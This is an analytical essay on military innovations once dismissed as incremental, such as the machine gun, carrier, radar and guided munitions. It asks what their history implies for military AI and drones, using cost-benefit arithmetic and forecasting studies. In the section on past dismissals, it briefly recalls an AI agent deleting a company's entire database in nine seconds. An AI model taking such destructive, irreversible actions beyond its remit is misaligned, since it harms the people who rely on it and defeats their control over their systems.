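# Military Innovations Dismissed as Incremental That Proved Transformative, and What They Imply for AI

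## What it means to call a new weapon incremental or transformative

Armed forces usually have to judge a new weapon before a major war has tested it. They must decide how many to buy, who will operate them and which older weapons to give up. These decisions depend on whether they expect the new weapon to do existing jobs somewhat better or to change how wars are fought. Officers and officials once made that judgement about the machine gun, the aircraft carrier, radar and guided bombs, and some expected too little of them. Their successors now have to judge military artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognises targets in images, steers drones when the radio link fails, sifts intelligence and helps to plan strikes.

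Doubters see such software as an improvement on existing methods. In *The Case for Caution* (2025), the former Pentagon official Morgan Plummer expects AI to speed up intelligence analysis, logistics and office work, but calls those gains "evolutionary" and sees no reason yet to rebuild the armed forces around them. Layton Mandle reaches much the same conclusion about small drones and AI-assisted targeting in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (around the start of 2025).

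Their opponents answer with historical examples. James Regens, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming the character of war*, places AI directly after the tank, the aeroplane, radar and the aircraft carrier. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff open their 2024 newspaper essay *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready* with the Maxim gun, the first fully automatic weapon. Paul Scharre (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future*, recalls an American general who in 1943 still thought the German tank offensive through France was an aberration. These examples imply that people said the same about weapons that went on to change war, though those earlier doubters may not have meant the same thing as today's.

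### Devices, and what armies do with them

An *invention* is a new device, and a *military innovation* is a change in how forces organise and fight that makes such a device matter in war. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* borrows a similar definition from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, who start from changes in the conduct of war. Its definition also includes innovations that involve no new machine.

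The tank shows that an invention can be in service long before the innovation built on it. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* recounts that armies first assigned tanks to the infantry, so the tanks moved only as fast as soldiers could walk. The innovation came when Germany combined tanks with radios, aircraft and motorised infantry and wrote the combination into its *doctrine*, the official teaching on how a force should fight.

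A new weapon is *incremental*, or evolutionary, if it improves how forces do existing tasks without changing which forces, tactics or plans win. It is *transformative*, or revolutionary, if it changes the fighting so much that forces that do not adapt lose to those that do. Both words describe the size of the eventual change. In ordinary speech they also suggest its pace, either small steps or a sudden jump, which causes much confusion because a weapon can improve in small steps for thirty years and still end up transformative.

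### The "revolution in military affairs"

The theory behind these words began in the Soviet Union. From the late 1970s, Soviet military writers, alarmed by American work on long-range guided weapons, argued that a "military-technical revolution" was under way. Their writings interested Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition. Marshall later remarked that it was odd that the Americans were laying the groundwork for the revolution while Soviet theorists thought about where it would lead.

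In August 1991, a few months after the Gulf War, Marshall's office began a formal assessment of whether the theorists were right. Marshall's military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, did the work, circulating the assessment in July 1992 and publishing it a decade later (Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*). Krepinevich concluded that a revolution had probably begun but was still at an early stage, roughly where tank and aircraft enthusiasts had stood in the early 1920s. The office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with another Soviet term, *revolution in military affairs* (RMA), because some readers took "military-technical" to mean only technology. Marshall thought this a serious misreading. Owen Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, quotes a memorandum in which Marshall wrote that technology "makes possible the revolution", which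 takes place only when new concepts of operation develop and, in many cases, new organisations.

Later authors often work from the definition in Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*. A military revolution occurs when forces apply new technologies across a significant number of military systems and combine them with new ways of operating and new organisation, so that the character and conduct of conflict fundamentally change. The result is a dramatic rise in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more. Krepinevich listed four elements:

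- technological change, such as the transistor;
- systems development, which turns the technology into usable weapons and sensors;
- operational innovation, a new way of fighting with them;
- organisational adaptation, meaning the units and command arrangements that the new way of fighting needs.

A military revolution requires every one of these elements, so no weapon is a revolution on its own, however good it is. Krepinevich found at most ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

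In 1995, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* called the word "revolution" misleading because it implies a suddenness that was missing from events. Krepinevich had already accepted that such changes can be slow. Navies took about half a century to get from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships with turbine engines. He considered the change revolutionary because of its magnitude and because people recognised within a fairly brief period that the old rules no longer held. He compared this to water, which cools gradually and then freezes at a particular temperature.

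The tenfold figure is hard to apply because Krepinevich also held that a revolution overturns the accepted ways of measuring military effectiveness. If he is right, there is no fixed scale for measuring a tenfold increase. For example, an aircraft carrier would add almost nothing to a fleet's rank if fleets were ranked by the weight of shell they can fire.

Even sceptics about the revolution in military affairs (RMA) accept that technology can change how people fight. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) recounts how the strategist Colin Gray separated the *nature* of war, the use of force to compel an enemy, from its *character*, the way people wage it at a given time. Gray accepted that information technology might change the character of war but denied that it would change its nature. AI will leave war a violent contest of wills, but that does not bear on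 whether AI is transformative in the sense used here.

### Four yardsticks and one weapon

Authors who disagree about whether a weapon is transformative are often measuring different things. They may be looking at its effect on tactics (how troops fight from day to day), force structure (the units, people and equipment that make up a force), the outcome of wars, or the balance of power between states. Cheap drones, the subject of much of the current debate, rate differently on each of these measures.

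The tactical case for calling drones transformative is strong. Scharre reports that they now cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine, ahead of artillery, and that constant observation from the air makes it hard for either army to mass troops. Doubters point to how often drones fail. The retired Marine colonel Thomas Greenwood, in *What Military Revolution?*, cites a British study which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot flies by video link, failed to reach their targets in 2024. The low price of these drones weakens that objection. A simple one can cost $500, according to figures that Wirtz takes from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. At that price, if four in five fail, Ukraine spends $2,500 for each drone that reaches its target.

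It is less clear how much damage the drones do when they reach their targets. Mandle reports that these drones account for only 10 to 15 percent of destroyed vehicles, and that most strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles have already stopped. Milley and Schmidt credit drones with two-thirds of Russia's tank losses. Part of that gap may come from how each source assigns credit when a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it out.

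The evidence on force structure is mixed. Mandle argues that Ukraine's independent drone units were a temporary adaptation, and points out that both sides later brought such units under central control, Ukraine by creating its Unmanned Systems Forces. But a separate drone force is itself a clear case of organisational adaptation, so the example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The United States has changed much less. By Scharre's figures, Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, and the US Navy turned its planned carrier-based combat drone into a tanker that refuels crewed fighters. Money can't be the main obstacle, since the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. The two countries differ in organisational change, which together with money makes up *adoption capacity*, or what a force needs to take up an innovation.

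Greenwood and Mandle judge drones "evolutionary" largely because neither side in the war has so far used them to achieve a decisive breakthrough. But a stalemate between two armies full of drones is what one would expect whether drones did very little or did a great deal for both sides. Krepinevich observed in his 1992 assessment that several competitors can adopt the same new weapons and methods, in which case all of them become far more effective and none dominates, as happened with the American and Japanese navies and aircraft carriers between the world wars. A comparison between a force that has adapted to drones and one that has not would be more telling.

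Scharre's evidence on the balance between states comes from the 39-day war between the United States and Iran in early 2026, in which Iran launched more than 4,400 drones. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends more than a hundred times what the attacker did. By Scharre's account, the United States used up roughly half its Patriot missiles. The balance did shift towards the weaker state, although Iranian missiles rather than drones did some of the costliest damage, including destroying a $300 million early-warning aircraft.

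### What a doubter may mean

Even with the yardstick settled, "it won't transform war" can express three different beliefs.

One doubt about a new weapon is that it does not work. Plummer notes, for example, that language models state falsehoods with confidence, that simple camouflage defeats image recognition, and that in one test marines hidden under a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. Trials can settle such claims. The claims also go out of date, because each describes a *limiting factor*, the one shortcoming, such as weight, range or reliability, that keeps a device from doing a given job at a given time. Once engineers remove the shortcoming, the doubt no longer applies, however sound it was when first raised.

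Another belief is that the device works but matters little. Mandle compares drones with the longbow and the repeating rifle, which let soldiers hit targets from farther away, and argues that greater range and efficiency don't amount to a revolution. No technical trial can refute this, even one in which the drone never misses, because the argument is about what follows from hitting the target.

The third is that the device will matter, but not yet. Plummer mainly argues that AI has revolutionary potential but is "not yet revolutionary in practice". Mandle similarly expects that swarms of fully autonomous drones would be revolutionary if anyone fielded them. Daniels reached a similar judgement in 2022 using Krepinevich's four elements, finding rapid technical progress, some early military systems, and almost no change in how American or Chinese forces operated or were organised.

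Doubters who say "not yet" and enthusiasts who say "soon" are both making forecasts that are hard to test. Lindsay (2023) joked that war at machine speed is ten years away "and it always will be". Plummer is more specific, saying that the armed forces should reorganise once AI is reliable, mature and decisive in combat. But a force may learn what is decisive only after the fighting has started. According to *Cavalry to Computer*, it took the Second World War to convince the American and Japanese navies that carriers would be the centre of their fleets. A doubter who waits for such proof needs a reason to think there will be time to act on it.

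None of these beliefs is a moral objection. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, complain that people go from "we should not do it" to "we cannot do it" when discussing machines that decide to kill. They think this is harmful because playing down what AI may become holds back research that could make it safer.

These differences limit what past mistakes can prove about AI. An officer who wrongly predicted that a new gun would always jam was mistaken about its reliability. That mistake is some reason to distrust present claims that AI is too brittle for combat, but no reason to think that a reliable AI targeting system would decide wars.

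### The four cases in outline

People who argue against doubting new weapons tend to cite the machine gun, the aircraft carrier, radar and precision munitions. (A *precision munition*, or guided munition, is a bomb, shell or missile that corrects its course towards a target after release.) All four succeeded, which is why people remember them. Choosing cases because they succeeded is called *selection on the outcome*, and it leaves out similar weapons that failed.

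| Weapon | First working device | Main period of doubt | First large-scale proof in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | 1884: Hiram Maxim's automatic gun | 1880s to 1914 | First World War, from 1914 |
| Aircraft carrier | 1918: HMS *Argus*, the first with a full-length flight deck | 1920s and 1930s | Battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, 1942 |
| Radar | Mid-1930s: experimental sets in several countries | Mid-1930s to 1941, varying by country | Battle of Britain, 1940 |
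| Precision munitions | 1943: German radio-guided bombs | 1940s to 1980s | North Vietnam, 1972; Gulf War, 1991 |

Some of these dates involve a choice. Counting Richard Gatling's hand-cranked gun of 1862 would move the first date back by two decades. Precision munitions have two dates in the last column because Greenwood finds that American forces used about as many laser-guided weapons in the 1972 bombing of North Vietnam as in the Gulf War, but got far more from them in the Gulf. From first device to proof, radar took about five years, the carrier 24, the machine gun 30, and guided weapons 29 or 48, depending on which war counts as proof. The intervals partly reflect when wars broke out. Radar was ready just before a great air battle, but more than twenty years passed between the first carrier and a major naval war.

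## The case that doubting new weapons has been the costlier mistake

Two arguments support the view that armed forces should worry more about doubting AI than about believing in it too soon. The first is that people doubted earlier weapons for much the same reasons and were wrong. The second rests on comparing the harm each mistake could do, and it would keep some force even if most of the earlier doubters had been right.

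### Who wants forces rebuilt around AI

The most powerful advocate of this view is the US government. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, predicted that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade. It told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". *Alignment* usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, so the department was accepting some misbehaving software in order to move faster. It gave no argument for why the risks of moving too slowly are greater.

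The department wants staff to redesign their work, not just do it faster. They are to imagine how they would have designed each procedure, tactic and operational concept if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. New commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a monthly board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Three days later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, presented the strategy at SpaceX. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* quotes him as saying that the United States would not win by "sprinkling AI onto old tactics like digital pixie dust" but by finding "entirely new ways of fighting".

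The services have taken the same position. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Department of the Navy copied the Pentagon's trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment into its own strategy. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink calls carrying out the plan "not optional".

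The tone is similar outside government. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, drew on more than a hundred officials, investors and academics for *Offset X Evolved* (2025). It reports that they agree the future of warfare has already arrived in Ukraine, while defence procurement remains too heavily invested in existing weapons. *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war* (Brest, 2026) reports Frank Kendall's view that autonomous weapons could leave the United States behind.

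Scharre gives the best reason to hurry. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, and because companies rather than governments build these models, every army will soon have similar ones. The advantage then goes to whichever force first learns to use the technology well. Scharre cites research by Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. If Biddle is right, few armies can count on winning through better equipment alone.

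Hill and Gerras make the clearest argument for redesigning command, rather than just speeding it up, in a 2024 essay. They expect sensors and autonomous weapons to produce decisions faster than people can approve them. They predict that officers will cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them unread, or quietly changing the software's settings. An Israeli user of a targeting system in Gaza described spending 20 seconds on each target and contributing only "a stamp of approval". A force that adds AI to its old command arrangements could therefore end up without real human control or the full speed of the machines.

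### The argument from past dismissals

Advocates' lists of famous weapons imply an argument with four steps:

1. Experienced officers doubted innovations such as the machine gun, the aircraft carrier, radar and guided bombs.
2. Their reasons resembled the ones people now give for doubting AI.
3. The innovations proved decisive.
4. So today's doubts about AI deserve little weight.

Scharre comes closest to making this argument, and has good evidence for the first step. The US Navy resisted the change from sail to steam, and even moved back toward sail after the Civil War. General Lesley McNair, who commanded the US Army's ground forces, dismissed the German tank offensive as an aberration and told the army's chief of staff that tanks should support the infantry instead of leading attacks. McNair's rank matters because the argument depends on doubters who were in a position to know better.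 Regens cites the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart's remark that the only thing harder than getting a new idea into the military mind is getting an old one out.

The third step is somewhat overstated. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* says that early enthusiasts for tanks and aircraft also erred by overselling both weapons, because they gave little thought to the doctrine, organisation and supplies the machines would need. A "decisive" weapon can also win a battle without ending the war. In Scharre's oldest example, English ships built around cannon defeated the Spanish Armada in 1588, but the war went on for another 16 years.

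The argument depends on the second step. The first and third could both be true and still have no bearing on AI if today's doubters have better reasons than McNair had. Similar wording isn't enough to link the cases, because people have called many weapons unreliable and some of them were. The argument needs a common cause that makes officers as likely to doubt a good new weapon as a bad one, so that their doubt is no evidence of the weapon's quality.

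Scharre proposes professional identity as such a cause, and the American experience with drones supports this fairly well. Navy submariners have largely welcomed underwater robots, which work alongside submarines. Naval aviators, who would have had to give up deck space and jobs to a combat drone, ended up with a tanker instead. The Air Force thought of its drone operators as pilots and resisted automatic take-off and landing, which the Army adopted first. The Army felt that soldiers should not fight from home, so it sent its operators to Iraq and Afghanistan. At any time about two-thirds of them were back in the United States between deployments and not flying, while the Air Force flew its drones from American bases. The Army and the Air Force were each sensible about one question and stubborn about the one that touched their image of themselves. The naval aviators also had a practical objection,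 because deck space on a carrier is scarce.

Doubt can also keep planners from seeing the evidence against it. War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the opening essay of the Hill and Gerras series, attacks the assumption that human intuition will always beat AI in war. Planners who believe this will fund only systems that keep people in charge, so they will never see the result that might change their minds. The essay also questions how far to trust experienced judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that crude statistical formulas predicted at least as accurately as clinicians. Daniel Kahneman held that expert intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular, practice is frequent and feedback is quick, and war offers little of any of these.

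Hill and Gerras are writing about combat decisions, but their point applies even more strongly to forecasts about weapons. An officer may make one or two such forecasts in a career and retire before anyone learns whether they were right. Enthusiasts have had no more practice. Hill and Blair (2025) open *Alien Oracles* with Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg and ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a plan that went against all training and experience. Grant took the city, but plans that really were hopeless have looked just as bad beforehand.

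This probably explains away some of the present doubt about AI, where the doubters are defending their own jobs. It does little to answer Plummer, a former Army officer outside the services, who complains of faults that others can check, such as software that invents facts and Pentagon computer systems too old to run advanced models safely. Scharre lists similar faults and recalls an AI agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026. But Scharre never takes the fourth step, and advises testing for such flaws and training people to work around them.

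Even if the argument showed that officers' doubts are worthless as evidence, it would only remove a reason to think AI won't transform war, not provide a reason to think it will. We also can't tell from the usual list of weapons whether officers doubt good and bad ones alike, because the weapons on it were chosen for having proved transformative.

### The argument from unequal errors

The other argument is that a country can lose a war by missing a transformation, whereas overbuying a disappointing weapon wastes money. If missing a transformation would be bad enough, it makes sense to prepare for one that probably won't happen. O'Hanlon (2022), writing for the Brookings Institution, took this view of new technology in general, calling it "among the most dangerous things a nation can do" to let an Achilles heel develop in its forces or infrastructure.

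Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of transforming war, and a country caught unprepared would suffer a loss of 100. A hedge, such as training a few units and keeping a production line open, costs 3 and would prevent half the loss.

- Without the hedge, the average loss is 10% × 100 = 10.
- With the hedge, the average loss is 10% × 50 = 5, plus the 3 that the hedge costs.

The hedge costs 3 and saves 5 on average, so it is worth buying, and it would be at any chance of transformation above 6 percent. A planner can be 90 percent sure that the doubters are right and still have good reason to spend the money. The argument's most attractive feature is that it doesn't require anyone to settle the debate about AI first.

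However, the argument from unequal errors supports less than its users sometimes want. Suppose a complete redesign of the armed forces would cost 20 and avert a loss of 100. At a 10 percent chance of transformation, it would save 10 on average, which is less than its cost. Redesign is worth its cost only if that chance is above 20 percent. The Department of War can reasonably ask for redesign because it treats the transformation as close to certain, but its case then depends on that forecast rather than on the inequality of the errors.

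The result also depends on how hard it is to catch up. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for rapid change and its delivery, which suggests that a military that started late would stay behind for some time. Yet Scharre describes how the Pentagon recovered quickly after taking years to respond seriously to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Once Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the forces fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. But those were long wars against much weaker enemies, and the 39-day war with Iran was too short for anyone to rebuild an army.

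### Thirty candidates and one budget

The main reply is that many technologies besides AI might transform war. Hypersonic missiles, quantum devices and directed-energy weapons such as lasers all have advocates, and a planner could easily list thirty candidates. Hedging all thirty at 3 each would cost 90, nearly as much as the loss each hedge is meant to reduce.

If each of the thirty had a 10 percent chance of proving transformative, hedging against all of them would still be worthwhile for anyone who could afford it, because the hedges would save 150 on average. But that assumes about three transformations from a single list, and Krepinevich counted at most ten since the fourteenth century. If only one of the thirty proves transformative, the hedges save 50 and cost 90. The planner therefore has to choose among them by deciding whose doubts are sound, which the argument had seemed to make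 unnecessary.

The Pentagon has already had to choose among technologies. In November 2025 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cut the list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six on the grounds that the longer list lacked focus, the University of Arizona reported. Applied AI stayed on the list, but the Pentagon must still choose among military AI projects, which range from drone swarms to planning software. A 2023 article in War on the Rocks warned that such projects might amount to "uneven experiments bound to fail more often than they succeed".

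Besides costing money, a hedge can reduce military readiness and weaken judgement. Plummer's main example is the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s, which the United States reorganised to fight with small nuclear weapons, leaving it less ready for other wars for nearly a decade. Probasco (2026), in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, considers how growing use of AI may affect military judgement. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, agree that AI is changing how commanders make decisions, but warn that competitive pressure for speed can leave less room for evaluation and debate. If lost readiness and weaker judgement raise the hedge's total cost from 3 to 6, it is no longer worthwhile at a 10 percent chance.

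Advocates can reasonably reply that small experiments cost far less than full adoption, and less than even a proper hedge. Suppose a field trial costs 0.3. Testing all thirty candidates then costs 9, and hedging the six that do best costs another 18, for a total of 27. If one candidate is real and has a four-in-five chance of being among those six, the policy saves 40 on average. The planner comes out 13 ahead, whereas hedging all thirty would have lost 40.

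The two camps agree more about testing than their rhetoric suggests. Hegseth promised quarterly combat trials in which forces fight each other using AI-coordinated swarms. Plummer opposes reorganising around AI for now, but also wants more field experiments, so that the Pentagon finds failures before it commits to buying.

Trials only help if they can produce unfavorable results, and the Department of War has made that harder by reviewing the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems. Some units have to fight without AI to show how much difference it makes. The department also plans to allocate money partly by how much people use each AI system, but people may use a system heavily because their superiors have told them to.

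Cheap trials can't settle some questions. Hill and Gerras want tests to determine whether AI can outperform the best human commanders, but they would accept that it can't only after good-faith research had failed repeatedly. They expect that research to take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. By that standard, the doubters could not be proved right in time to affect any decision the Pentagon now faces. A small trial can show whether a drone finds its target when the enemy jams its radio link, but it is much less able to show how 100,000 such drones would affect the course of a war.

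## The case that most promised revolutions were rightly doubted

A planner choosing among thirty candidate technologies needs to know how often promised revolutions in warfare happen. People who doubt military AI say they seldom do. Promoters have announced many over the past century, and an officer who doubted every one would usually have been right. That history doesn't settle anything about AI, but it suggests how sceptical the planner should be before looking at the details.

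### What today's doubters argue

The doubters agree that people oversell drones and AI, but they disagree about which claims go too far. Mandle emphasizes countermeasures. A new offensive weapon can look revolutionary simply because defences have not yet caught up, and by the end of 2024 they were catching up with drones. Britain and Ukraine were developing lasers to shoot drones down, and Ukraine was listening for incoming ones with mobile phones and microphones on six-foot poles. Mandle adds that drones do not replace soldiers. Ukraine could build millions of drones and still run short of soldiers, so Mandle expected Russia's larger army to outlast Ukraine's.

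Greenwood accepts that drones have transformed the battlefield in Ukraine but denies that this amounts to a revolution in military affairs. Enemies copy a new weapon or, if they can't, work around it. The Viet Cong answered American air power with 155 miles of tunnels near Saigon, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan answered American firepower with roadside bombs. Greenwood also cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who suspects that the drone war in Ukraine owes a good deal to its static front lines and may not be a guide to other wars.

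Wirtz applies to drones six cautions that Colin Gray published in 1996, when the promised revolution was in information technology:

- A method that worked yesterday may fail tomorrow because the enemy saw it work.
- Weapons spread, especially when commercial firms develop the technology.
- A force that relies on information becomes vulnerable to losing it.
- Older weapons stay useful, and new technology often improves them.
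- Change is nonlinear, so the next decade may not continue the trends of the last.
- Historical analogies can mislead.

Enemy reactions, the spread of weapons and new vulnerabilities are good reasons to think no country will keep an advantage in drones for long. They are weaker reasons to think drones matter little, because a weapon can transform war without giving either side a lasting advantage, as the aircraft carrier did. Gray's point about nonlinear change is also a reason not to be sure that AI will stay a minor aid. Wirtz is more cautious than either camp. He treats drones as the next phase of the information revolution and expects some later technology to push them into the background.

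The defence analyst John Arquilla doubts that AI will let strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's homeland, win wars by itself. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), he reports that Air Force generals hope it finally will. Bombing alone failed to win in Korea and Vietnam, and he counts the 2026 war with Iran as another failure. On this view the strategy is the problem, so faster targeting won't help. The Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour would leave under four seconds for each decision. But Arquilla thinks that Ukraine's use of AI to steer drones "heralds a transformation in military affairs".

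Mandle and Arquilla disagree partly because they wrote about eighteen months apart. Mandle argued that drones would become revolutionary only with full autonomy. By August 2026, Arquilla was describing Ukrainian operators who each guide several drones towards the battle, pick out targets and leave the final strike to AI. The AI also takes over when jamming cuts the radio link. This falls short of full autonomy because a person still chooses the targets, but it weakens two of the limits Mandle relied on, jamming and the need for a pilot for every drone. Arquilla also credits these drones with helping to slow the Russian advance to a lower daily pace than that of the British at the Somme in 1916. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to AI rather than to ordinary drones, mines and artillery.

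### What lists of famous mistakes leave out

Because of selection on the outcome, advocates' lists of wrongly dismissed weapons omit the ones that officers dismissed and that came to nothing.

Suppose promoters put forward 100 new technologies, 10 of which will transform war. Doubters dismiss 5 of those 10 and 72 of the other 90.

- They dismiss 5 + 72 = 77 technologies in all.
- Of those 77, 5 are transformative, which is 6.5 percent.
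- Of the 23 they accept, 5 are transformative, which is about 22 percent.

These doubters missed half of the real revolutions, enough to fill a history book, but their doubt was still useful evidence. A technology on the list had a 10 percent chance of being transformative, and a lower chance if they dismissed it.

The result depends on how many duds the doubters dismissed. In each row below, they wrongly dismiss the same five transformative technologies.

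| Duds dismissed, out of 90 | Total dismissed | Chance that a dismissed technology is transformative |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 77 | 6.5% |
| 45 | 50 | 10% |
| 30 | 35 | 14% |

In the middle row, the doubters did no better than chance. In the bottom row, the innovations they dismissed were more likely to prove transformative than the ones they accepted. A list of the five famous mistakes would be the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to tell which kind of doubters we are dealing with.

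Even useful doubt doesn't justify doing nothing. The hedge in the earlier example was worth buying at any chance above 6 percent. A technology that the better doubters had dismissed would still have a 6.5 percent chance, which would barely justify the hedge but not a redesign of the whole force.

Scholars of military innovation have had a similar problem with the technologies that forces did adopt. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, cites a review by Adam Grissom, who found that researchers were studying only reforms that made forces more effective. Stephen Rosen's influential *Winning the Next War* left out mistaken innovations because he searched for clear American examples and found none. Anyone who learns about innovation from successful cases will naturally conclude that forces should innovate more.

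Doubters also choose their examples selectively. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* draws on the history of "miracle weapons" to question Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to field large numbers of cheap, advanced weapons. Greenwood borrows from Stephen Biddle a list of six inventions that led military thinkers to expect too much: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The other side often cites the machine gun and the aeroplane as weapons from which officers expected too little. Both lists can be accurate, because some people expected a new weapon to end war while others thought it a toy.

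### Four promises that failed

Many promised revolutions could be listed as failures, including the mitrailleuse, a volley gun that disappointed the French army in 1870, and the interwar predictions that bombers would win wars almost unaided. The four cases below are better evidence of the harm that comes from believing such promises, because in each one an army or government committed itself to the idea.

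**Pentomic divisions.** In 1956 and 1957 the US Army began to replace the regiments in its infantry divisions with five "battle groups". The groups were to spread out so that one nuclear weapon could not destroy them all, and the divisions received nuclear rockets. President Eisenhower's budgets favoured the Air Force and its bombers, so the Army also had a financial reason to want a nuclear role. The design was too demanding for commanders, who had to control five scattered groups directly with inadequate radios and too few armoured carriers. The Army began to abandon it in 1961. There is no separate cost figure for the experiment, but the Army had to reorganise twice in less than a decade. The nuclear weapons worked, but the planners had misjudged which war they would fight and how much one headquarters could manage.

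In Operation Igloo White, from late 1967 to early 1973, American aircraft scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. The sensors picked up sound and vibration, computers in Thailand calculated where trucks were heading, and controllers sent aircraft to bomb them. Estimates put the cost at about $1 billion a year. In the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks, more than American intelligence thought North Vietnam owned. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the trail.

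The sensors could pick up the sound of a convoy but couldn't confirm that bombs had hit it, and the North Vietnamese learned to deceive them and to use other roads. Doubters were right that the barrier would not stop the supplies. But much the same combination of sensors, computers and strike aircraft served the United States well in the Gulf War of 1991, so they would have been wrong to conclude that it could never work.

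In 2003 the US Army began full development of Future Combat Systems, a family of light vehicles, robots, drones and sensors joined by one network. The vehicles were meant to be light enough to be flown to a war, and to survive by knowing where the enemy was instead of by carrying heavy armour. The projected cost rose from about $90 billion to more than $160 billion. Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on the programme. The Army had started before most of the critical technologies were mature, and roadside bombs in Iraq had shown that thinly armoured vehicles were vulnerable to threats their sensors missed.

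At least one doubter predicted this. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, recalls claims from the 1990s that fast, lightly protected vehicles relying on sensor networks would replace the Abrams tank. O'Hanlon's 2000 book, published three years before full development began, found little support for these claims in engine or armour trends. With the benefit of hindsight, Alexander Kott, the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, later reached the same conclusion. He argued in War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the necessary technology was decades away.

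**British armour.** Between the world wars the British army adopted tank warfare eagerly, and it fought worse as a result. Kuo contrasts it with the German army, which mechanized the methods of 1918, in which infantry, artillery and other arms fought together. Britain built armoured brigades almost entirely from tanks and expected them to fight with little help from other arms. These brigades did badly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. In Operation Battleaxe, a three-day attack in June 1941, Britain lost about 90 tanks, nearly half of those it had sent, many of them to well-placed anti-tank guns. Its units then had to relearn in battle how to work with other arms, which the army had neglected in peacetime.

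British reformers went too far in separating tanks from infantry, although most accounts of the tank focus on conservative officers who tied the two together. Britain and Germany both believed the tank was transformative, but only Germany organised for it well. Asking only whether the tank was transformative would therefore not have revealed Britain's mistake.

Kuo traces such failures to a gap between an army's commitments and its resources. An overcommitted army that is short of money is tempted to gamble on a new capability and pay for it by cutting old ones before anyone knows whether the new one works. The Pentomic Army fits this pattern quite well. Kuo warned in 2021 that the United States was again under pressure to bet heavily on new capabilities and give up traditional ones.

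Competition for money also encourages exaggeration. A programme manager who promises a modest improvement may lose funding to one who promises a revolution, so some bold promises about AI would reach the Pentagon whether or not they were true.

These four cases show how a promised revolution can fail, but examples picked for their outcomes, whether failures or successes, can't show how often promises fail. Estimating that rate requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

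### How accurate the forecasts have been

The most systematic study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Philip Perconti, who were both at the Army Research Laboratory. They searched for publications from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020, and drew 81 forecasts from five bodies of work, including a magazine article, O'Hanlon's book and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

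The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as vehicles, guns and armour averaged 0.65. Richard Albright had found a similar split in predictions that futurists made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields.

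These results are a problem for anyone who doubts military AI mainly because they expect the promised systems not to work. Most of the systems promised in the 1990s came to exist, and the forecasts about information systems did best. But the scoring was generous, because a forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally by 2020. Some forecasts were also easy, such as the prediction that computers would be widespread on the battlefield. By contrast, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year, which probably explains part of the gap.

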